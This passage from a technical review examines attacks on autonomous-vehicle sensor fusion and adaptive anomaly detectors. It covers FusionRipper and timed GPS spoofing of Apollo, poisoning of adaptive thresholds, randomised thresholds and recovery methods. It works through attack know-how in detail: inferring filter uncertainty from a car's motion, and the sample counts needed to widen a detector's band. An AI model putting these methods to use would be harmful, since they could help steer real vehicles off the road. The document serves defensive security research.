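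In FusionRipper, the attacker infers the filter's uncertainty from the car's movement. The attacker follows the car, applies a small, constant false shift and watches whether the car begins to stray. If it does, the filter is probably uncertain, and the attacker increases the shift rapidly. Keeping the filter's internal state secret would not prevent this, because the attacker only needs to see how the car moves.

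The attack worked on six recorded drives. Given two minutes and the best settings for each drive, it took the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the wrong lane in at least 91.3%. When the researchers chose settings using other drives, the success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%, respectively. These lower rates are better estimates of what an attacker could expect, because the higher ones assume that the attacker happens to choose the best settings.

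The attack rarely succeeded without both stages. On the recording from Apollo's own developers, the complete attack succeeded in 98% of off-road attempts, compared with 14.1% using only the constant shift, 10.1% starting immediately with the rapidly growing shift, and 3.7% using random false positions. These results strongly support letting the test attacker plan a whole sequence, because simpler tests would have made the same filter look far safer.

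The researchers changed recorded data and ran the full Apollo system in a simulator, where the car hit a barrier or a stop sign. They never broadcast false satellite signals to a moving car. For five of the six drives they had no suitable lidar map, so they assumed perfect lidar positions with a typical level of stated uncertainty, which should have made the attack harder. They had only one production-grade filter to test, so the success rates may not apply to other companies' vehicles.

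In an account published by Synced (2021), the researchers said they had warned 29 companies developing or testing autonomous vehicles. Seventeen had begun to investigate by January 2021, and one was working on a fix.

### How the vehicle's motion changes the risk

*Drift with Devil* found no significant effect from the motion sensors. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) later disputed this in *The Ghost Navigator*, arguing that earlier work concentrated on steady driving. They built their own position filter and fed it simulated data without sensor noise, so that they could vary only the vehicle's motion.

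Harder acceleration increased the filter's gain for satellite positions, so each false position moved the estimate farther. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², the error from a constant false shift was about 16% larger than expected. When both speed and turning rate rose, it was up to 31% larger. Changing the turning rate at a constant speed made less than 2% difference on average. The project page for *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) adds that the gain is lower when the vehicle is stationary or slowing down.

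The filter's use of satellite speed measurements seems to explain part of this. When the researchers removed those measurements, the error was the same at every acceleration they tried, but it was still about 17% larger than expected.

They then timed attacks on Apollo to moments when the car was accelerating or cruising. With deliberately large errors in the attacker's measurements and timing, their method took the car off the road in 82% of attempts and into the wrong lane in 73.5%, compared with 59.5% and 45.5% for FusionRipper. The new method was also more predictable. It averaged 16.6 seconds to force the car off the road, with a standard deviation of 3.6 seconds, while FusionRipper averaged 20.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 12.3.

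This comparison may exaggerate the new method's advantage. *Drift with Devil* had reported success rates of 84.3% and 74.2% for FusionRipper with tripled position errors, apparently on the same recording, which are slightly better than the new method's. The 2025 tests also included delays in the attacker's reactions, which could account for some of the difference. The new method's attacks started only in three stretches of acceleration and three of cruising from one recording, so there is limited evidence that its timing works elsewhere.

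The researchers also tested the attack on a real vehicle running Apollo and made it hit the kerb. They fed false positions into its software instead of broadcasting them. The vehicle's top speed was 4.5 m/s (about 10 mph), so the test doesn't show what would happen at motorway speeds.

Engineers should test more than steady driving. A filter that recalculates its gain many times a second may be secure on a straight road but vulnerable as the car pulls away from a junction. Attackers can see a car accelerate, so they can time an attack without access to its software.

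### Image defences that adapt to each input

In image recognition, adaptive defences have already failed under harder tests. Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined nine defences that adjust to each image in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). Some try to clean the image before a neural network classifies it, and others change the network itself. The researchers gave the attacker full access to each defence, except for the state of any random number generator.

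The main measure was robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after an attacker has slightly changed their pixels. For all nine defences, robust accuracy was lower in the review than the original developers had reported. For example, Yoon and colleagues reported 69.7% for their defence, but the review measured 33.7%.

Croce and colleagues also measured each network without its adaptive defence. Four of the defences made an already robust network slightly easier to fool, and one made no difference. The remaining four helped networks that had little or no robustness of their own, but none of these reached 34% accuracy under attack. Good static networks, which don't change after training, did considerably better. The adaptive defences needed between two and 518 times as much computation as the networks they protected.

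A weak test can make a defence look effective. Kang and colleagues tested theirs with images altered to fool the original network, but their software returned the unaltered image whenever an attack failed to fool that network, so most of the supposed attacks were ordinary images. In their review, Croce and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 60.9% with this method. When they made sure that the images were properly altered, it fell to 52.2%, below the original network's 53.9%.

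These results don't apply directly to an adaptive threshold. The review covered classifiers of small images, and most of the defences ran a complicated calculation for each image. A rule that changes a single threshold is much easier to analyse, which helps both engineers who want to test it properly and attackers.

AdROD, the camera defence that runs random copies of a detector, did better against informed attackers. The 2022 review excluded defences that rely on randomness alone, so its negative findings may not carry over to AdROD. But to show that adaptation is the best use of the extra computation, AdROD would have to beat the best static defence at the same false alarm rate, as well as the undefended detector.

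### Which methods have faced an informed attacker

The table covers the main methods described so far. A "no" in the last column means that the method's security against such an attacker is unknown, not that the method is insecure.

| Method | What changes during the drive | Attack tested | Designed around the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar CFAR variants | Threshold, from nearby cells | None | No |
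| Lidar snow and dust filters | Search radius or brightness limit | None | No |
| Camera thresholds for each weather | Threshold | None | No |
| Position filters with adaptive noise settings | Q, R or both | None | No |
| RACCON | Threshold, from the driving environment | False messages with errors of various sizes | Only by varying the error |
| Mohammadi and colleagues' GPS detector | Width of the alarm band | Steps below a separate fixed limit | No |
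| Bian and colleagues' detector | Prediction model | Blocked signals | No |
| Akowuah and Kong's detector | Drift allowance, b | Six simple attacks | No |
| Zhang and colleagues' 2022 detector | Window length | False offsets, delays and replays | No |
| Xu and colleagues' detector | τ, from the time needed to recover | False offsets, delays and replays | No |
| Ghafouri and colleagues' water network detector | τ, on a daily schedule | Attack at the most damaging hour | Yes |
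| AdROD-I | Threshold for disputed boxes | Patches designed against sample copies | Yes, except for the random numbers |
| AdROD-II's trigger | When the copies run | Ordinary patches | No |
| SAVIOR | Nothing; τ and b are fixed | Readings just below the threshold | Yes |
| AVMON | Nothing; the threshold is fixed | Readings just below the threshold | Yes |
| Apollo's position filter | Gain and gate, from the filter's uncertainty | FusionRipper and the 2025 attack | Yes, judging its state from the car's movement |

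Of the methods that adapt a camera threshold, an alarm threshold or a filter's noise settings on a vehicle, only AdROD-I was tested against attackers who knew the update rule. The attacker on the water network also knew every threshold, but those thresholds followed a timetable that false readings could not change. Such testing matters most for the detectors that adapt to a deadline, because they deliberately relax when sensor readings suggest the vehicle is safe.

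## Keeping an attacker from moving the threshold

If a threshold adapts to recent readings, an attacker can move it with false ones. In a poisoning attack, someone feeds the vehicle readings that pass the current test but shift the threshold, so that a more harmful reading passes later. Engineers can slow this shift, limit it or make the threshold harder to predict. Each safeguard has a drawback, usually slower adaptation or more false alarms.

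### How quickly false readings widen a band

The following calculation is illustrative and does not come from a published study. A detector keeps a running estimate, σ², of the variance of its prediction errors, and raises an alarm when an error exceeds 5σ. After each accepted error, e, it changes the estimate to

σ² + (e² − σ²)/n.

An attacker keeps every error at 4σ and alternates its sign, so the average error stays at zero. Because e² is then 16σ², each sample multiplies the variance by 1 + 15/n. The band doubles in width once the variance has quadrupled, which takes ln 4 / ln(1 + 15/n) samples. The detector then accepts errors up to ten times the original σ.

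The table compares this with a genuine doubling of the noise, at ten samples a second.

| n | Attacker doubles the band | Band widens halfway to the right width after real noise doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93 samples, 9 seconds | About a minute |
| 120,000 | 11,000 samples, 18 minutes | About two hours |

The GPS detector with adaptive DBSCAN, which starts from 120,000 clean samples, resembles the case in the second row. Slow updating resists poisoning, but it makes the threshold equally slow to adapt to real changes in weather. In both rows, the attacker moves the threshold faster than the weather does because the false errors grow as the band widens.

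A large n therefore helps only if the attacker runs out of time. An attacker who can follow a car for two minutes, as in the FusionRipper tests, could poison the first detector but not the second.

Such a crude attack would be easy to notice because normally distributed noise exceeds 4σ only about once in 16,000 samples, and a simple count of large errors would reveal 93 in a row. With errors of 1.5σ, which are common in normal driving, the attacker would need about 1,110 samples at n = 1,000, or just under two minutes.

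### Stopping the updates when false alarms rise

An attacker can also move the centre of the band instead of widening it. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that averages its last n data points and raises an alarm when a new point lies more than a fixed radius from the average. The attacker knows the detector's exact state and adds points at the edge of the accepted region, on the side of the planned attack. Each point moves the average by 1/n of the radius, so i points move it by i/n radii.

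If the detector never discards old points, the shift is at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Moving the average by three radii then takes about 19n false points instead of 3n. But the detector also gradually stops adjusting to honest changes.

Choosing more carefully which old point to discard did not stop attackers. Kloft and Laskov tested this on recorded web requests with a window of 250 points, replacing the stored point most similar to each new one. Attackers still got all 20 types of exploit accepted after replacing at most 35% of the window.

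A better protection is a steady supply of honest data. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the points, the expected shift never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν)

radii, however long the attack lasts. False points push the average outwards, while honest points pull it back harder the farther it has moved. At a share of 5% the limit is 0.053 radii, at 20% it is 0.25, and at 50% it is a full radius.

This limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points. As the average moves, some honest points fall outside the radius, where they cause false alarms and no longer pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov add a stopping rule. If the false alarm rate exceeds a chosen level, α, the detector reloads a safe state and temporarily stops updating. With an attacker's share of 5% and α at 0.5%, the limit on the shift is 0.058 radii, slightly higher than before.

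In a test on web traffic, one exploit required a shift of 0.18 radii. The theory predicted that the attacker would need 15.2% of the traffic to cause that shift. The attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

The limit is less useful for a single vehicle. Someone who takes over its satellite signal supplies all the satellite positions during the attack, so ν is 1 and there is no limit. The limit could matter more for a threshold learned from a whole fleet, where one attacker would probably contribute only a small share of the data.

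The stopping rule is also harder to apply on the road, because it is unclear which alarms are false while a vehicle is driving. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate. A vehicle could instead test its current threshold on stored clean readings, but those might have been recorded in different weather. If it froze updates whenever alarms increased, it would also freeze them at the start of a storm, when the threshold needs to adapt.

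The rule also would not catch the attack in the first calculation, because a wider band accepts more untampered readings and so reduces false alarms. Engineers would need a separate limit on the width of the band.

### Poisoning tests on a water plant

Industrial control systems are a closer comparison to vehicles because their detectors also check sensor readings against a model of physical behaviour. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses recent readings and then reconstructs them. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor and periodically retrains on readings that caused no alarm. In their first study, it resisted poisoning in all ten relevant attacks from a water treatment dataset.

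Their next study reversed that conclusion. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, simulated seven attacks based on the same dataset, and all seven succeeded with at least one detector setting. The attacker knew the detector completely but controlled only one sensor. In one method, the attacker moved the false readings towards the planned attack in the largest steps that caused no alarm, and the detector retrained after each step.

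Lowering the threshold made poisoning harder. In one attack, the false water level fell gradually so that a tank would overflow. At a threshold of 0.2, one or two poisoned samples were enough for the attack to succeed. At 0.1, it failed unless the detector examined sequences of only two readings. The researchers could lower the threshold to 0.05 without causing false alarms on the dataset.

Narrowing the band would slow the attacker but would probably cause more false alarms. In the illustrative detector with n = 1,000, suppose the engineers narrow the band from 5σ to 3σ and the attacker reduces the errors from 4σ to 2.4σ. The attacker then needs 292 samples instead of 93 to double the band. But with normally distributed noise, false alarms rise from one every two days to one every 37 seconds.

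Longer sequences also helped. For one attack that set the water level falsely low, the number of poisoned samples needed rose from one with two-reading sequences to 32 with 30-reading sequences. The detector's average F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with sequences of 10 to 40. On a vehicle, the main drawback could be delay, since the alarm may come after the detection deadline if the window is longer.

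Kravchik and colleagues then ran two detectors in parallel, one using sequences of two readings and the other sequences of 22. Either could raise the alarm. In the harder of two tests, the attacker needed 62 poisoned samples to get past both detectors, compared with eight and five to get past each alone. In the easier test, the numbers were 12, five and three. These tests used artificial signals, so the size of the benefit on a vehicle is uncertain. A second detector also adds its own false alarms.

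The study gives vehicle engineers good reasons to try tight thresholds and parallel detectors, but they can't reuse its figures. The plant recorded one reading a second, and the detector retrained periodically instead of updating with each reading. Computing the attacks took about 28 to 84 seconds per step in the reported timings, and the researchers didn't try them on a running plant. A detector that updates one variance, as in the first calculation, is much easier to attack in real time.

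### Drawing the threshold at random

An attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it. If the vehicle draws its threshold at random, the attacker has to choose between a small attack that will go unnoticed and a larger one that might be detected. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) works out how often to use each threshold.

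They describe each threshold by T, the average number of time steps between the false alarms it causes. A higher threshold gives a larger T but lets a larger attack pass. At the start of each period, the defender draws T from a fixed list. The attacker knows the system, the list and the defender's costs, but not the value drawn. The defender's cost is

c/T + damage from an undetected attack,

where c is the cost factor for false alarms. A detected attack earns the attacker nothing.

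The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender chooses the probabilities so that several sizes of attack cause the same expected damage, so the attacker has no single best size to aim for.

Umsonst and colleagues calculated an example for a simulated system of four connected water tanks, with c = 43,200. The table shows their probabilities for one known attacker. The damage figures follow from these probabilities and the model's equations.

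| T, in steps | Chance of drawing it | Damage from largest hidden attack | Chance that this attack stays hidden | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3% | 534 | 100% | 534 |
| 1,000 | 16.7% | 801 | 66.7% | 534 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,067 | 50% | 534 |
| 100,000 | 6.7% | 1,334 | 40% | 534 |
| 1,000,000 | 33.3% | 1,601 | 33.3% | 534 |

The list also included T = 10, but its false alarms cost too much for the defender ever to use it.

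If the attacker knew the threshold, the best fixed choice would be T = 1,000, with an overall loss of about 844. Randomising the threshold cuts this by 19%, to about 685. Expected damage falls by a third, from 801 to 534, but false alarms become 3.5 times as frequent, rising from one every 1,000 steps on average to one every 285.

The paper proves that randomising is worthwhile only if the expected damage at the loosest threshold is at least as large as the saving in false alarms from moving to that threshold from the next strictest one. With the values in this example, the defender should always use the loosest threshold if fewer than about one period in 4,100 contains an attack. Attacks on cars may well be rarer than that, but a crash could also do far more harm, relative to a false alarm, than this example assumes.

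The model assumes that the threshold stays constant throughout an attack and that detection removes all the attacker's gain. Both assumptions favour the defender more on a water system than on a road, where a car might crash seconds after an alarm, or the attacker might want the emergency stop that the alarm causes. An attacker could also try to infer the threshold by sending small errors and watching how the car responds. The model rules this out by also assuming that the threshold can't be estimated from the measurements.

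### Caps and a slower reference

A cap limits the attacker's gain even if the attack never ends. Kravchik and colleagues' network had a built-in cap because its final layer could produce only values between −1 and 1. With unlimited time, their attacks could make the detector accept any reading except those this range ruled out.

In the illustrative detector, engineers could cap the band at twice its clean width, which would limit the errors an attacker could hide to ten times the original σ. But if the real noise tripled, the capped band would be too narrow and cause a false alarm about every two minutes. Capping a radar's CFAR threshold would involve the same trade-off under jamming.

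Engineers can also limit how much each reading can widen the band. If the detector treats any error above 2σ as 2σ when it updates the variance, doubling the band takes 463 samples at n = 1,000 instead of 93. The band would also widen more slowly when a real storm produced large errors.

The vehicle could also run a fast estimate beside a slow one. Suppose it uses the band with n = 1,000 but never lets it grow wider than 1.5 times the width of a band with n = 120,000. An attacker could reach that limit in about six seconds, but would then have to wait for the slow band to widen. If the real noise doubled, the limit would cause a false alarm about every nine minutes until the slow band caught up.

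The slow band needs its own test for which readings to accept. If it learned from every reading that passed the wider fast band, an attacker could double it in about eight minutes, instead of the 18 minutes in the first calculation. Kravchik and colleagues' parallel detectors offer some support for this design, but they differed in sequence length rather than learning speed.

An attacker can't poison a reference during the drive if it was fixed beforehand. *TRACER* (2026), a recovery method for adaptive cruise control, uses journeys without attacks to set limits for normal car-following, and starts recovery when the car's behaviour leaves those limits. However, normal behaviour missing from the recorded journeys could also trigger recovery.

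### Taking the signal from another sensor

If the readings under test also set the threshold, an attacker has to falsify only one sensor. A vehicle can avoid this by using a different sensor to decide when to adjust the threshold. For example, it could widen the gate for satellite positions only when the inertial sensors show rough motion, or lower a camera threshold in rain only when the lidar also detects rain.

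If the vehicle sets the camera's threshold using noise estimated from a second sensor, such as lidar, an attacker has to falsify both sensors consistently. This measures the camera's noise less directly, because the effect of rain on the lidar doesn't show how badly a particular camera image has degraded. The vehicle also needs a rule for when the second sensor fails, and an attacker may be able to cause that failure.

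The second sensor must also not lose influence just because the first disagrees with it, as the lidar did under FusionRipper.

### Correcting a distance instead of stopping

Once an alarm sounds, the vehicle has to act without the suspect readings. Xu and colleagues list three common approaches: restarting the system, replacing those readings with a model's predictions, and switching to a recovery controller that returns the vehicle to a safe state.

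Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, took the second approach in April 2026, with a method that corrects the distance measured by a depth camera:

1. A pretrained forecasting model, Chronos, predicts the distance from recent readings and estimates its own uncertainty.
2. A small network with 921 trainable parameters uses the forecast to calculate a correction to the measured distance.
3. The software compares the camera's distance with the lidar's.
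4. If they agree closely, it keeps the camera's distance. As the disagreement grows, it gives more weight to the corrected distance, until that replaces the measurement entirely.

The software uses the lidar to decide when to correct a distance, but not to supply the replacement value. The test car's lidar was too sparse for that. Under strong simulated attacks, its distance error was 0.600, compared with 0.503 for Chronos alone, 0.450 for a Kalman filter and 0.323 for the full method. The software also sets the conversion between lidar and camera distances once, at the start of each run, so later false readings can't shift it.

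Tsai and colleagues then drove a small car around an indoor map. They covered the stop sign in the car's view with an adversarial patch for 0.5 to 3 seconds.

| Test | Successful stops | Average braking delay in successful stops |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30 of 30 | 0.16 s |
| Attack, no correction | 5 of 30 | 2.65 s |
| Attack with correction | 24 of 30 | 0.19 s |

The improvement is large but comes from a small test. The paper also describes ten runs with two stops each, which would make 20 stops per row instead of 30. Most of the remaining failures occurred in attacks lasting three seconds, when the forecast ran too long without a good reading. The calculations were done on a separate server and took about 49 milliseconds per frame.

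The attacks weren't designed around the correction rule. An attacker could keep the camera's error just small enough to avoid triggering the rule, and the false distance would pass through unchanged. An attacker could also block the lidar. The software gives the corrected distance full weight whenever the lidar is missing, so the car would have to rely on the corrected distance even while the camera was working normally.

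Correcting one reading may also leave the attack's earlier effects in place. *TRACER* points out that restoring a car's speed doesn't restore its distance from the car ahead. If an attack makes a car drive 1 m/s too fast for five seconds, the gap is five metres too short even after the speed is corrected. Recovery therefore has to restore speed and spacing together.

### When the attacker wants the alarm

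Some attackers may want to be detected. If every alarm causes an emergency stop, a brief false signal is enough to stop a car on a motorway. Kloft and Laskov mention a related attack on computer networks, in which someone sends junk data to cause so many false alarms that the operators switch the detector off.

Sensitive detectors make this easier. Random noise alone sharply raised the false alarm rate of Xu and colleagues' detector, so an attacker who can add similar noise could probably trigger the recovery controller repeatedly without faking a particular object or position.

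One remedy is to treat an alarm as evidence of an attack instead of acting on it automatically. In the earlier example, with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, only about one alarm in 1,000 was correct. Each further independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99, so a second raises the probability to 9% and a third to 91%.

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) presents a recovery method based on this kind of reasoning. In simulations of a pole balanced on a moving cart, the method substantially outperformed existing methods for estimating a system's state under attack, especially when attacks were long or affected several sensors. It still needs testing on real vehicles.

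The calculation works only if the alarms are independent. Three alarms from one faulty sensor may provide little more evidence than one, and an attacker who can provoke alarms makes the assumed 1% false alarm rate wrong. Alarms from sensors that the attacker would have to disturb separately are stronger evidence.

Waiting for more alarms also uses up time before the detection deadline. A vehicle could respond to the first alarm by freezing its threshold updates, giving the suspect sensor less weight and slowing gently to leave a larger gap. It would stop fully only if the evidence grew stronger or the remaining sensors could no longer support safe driving. An attacker could still slow the vehicle, but would find it harder to make it stop in a live lane.
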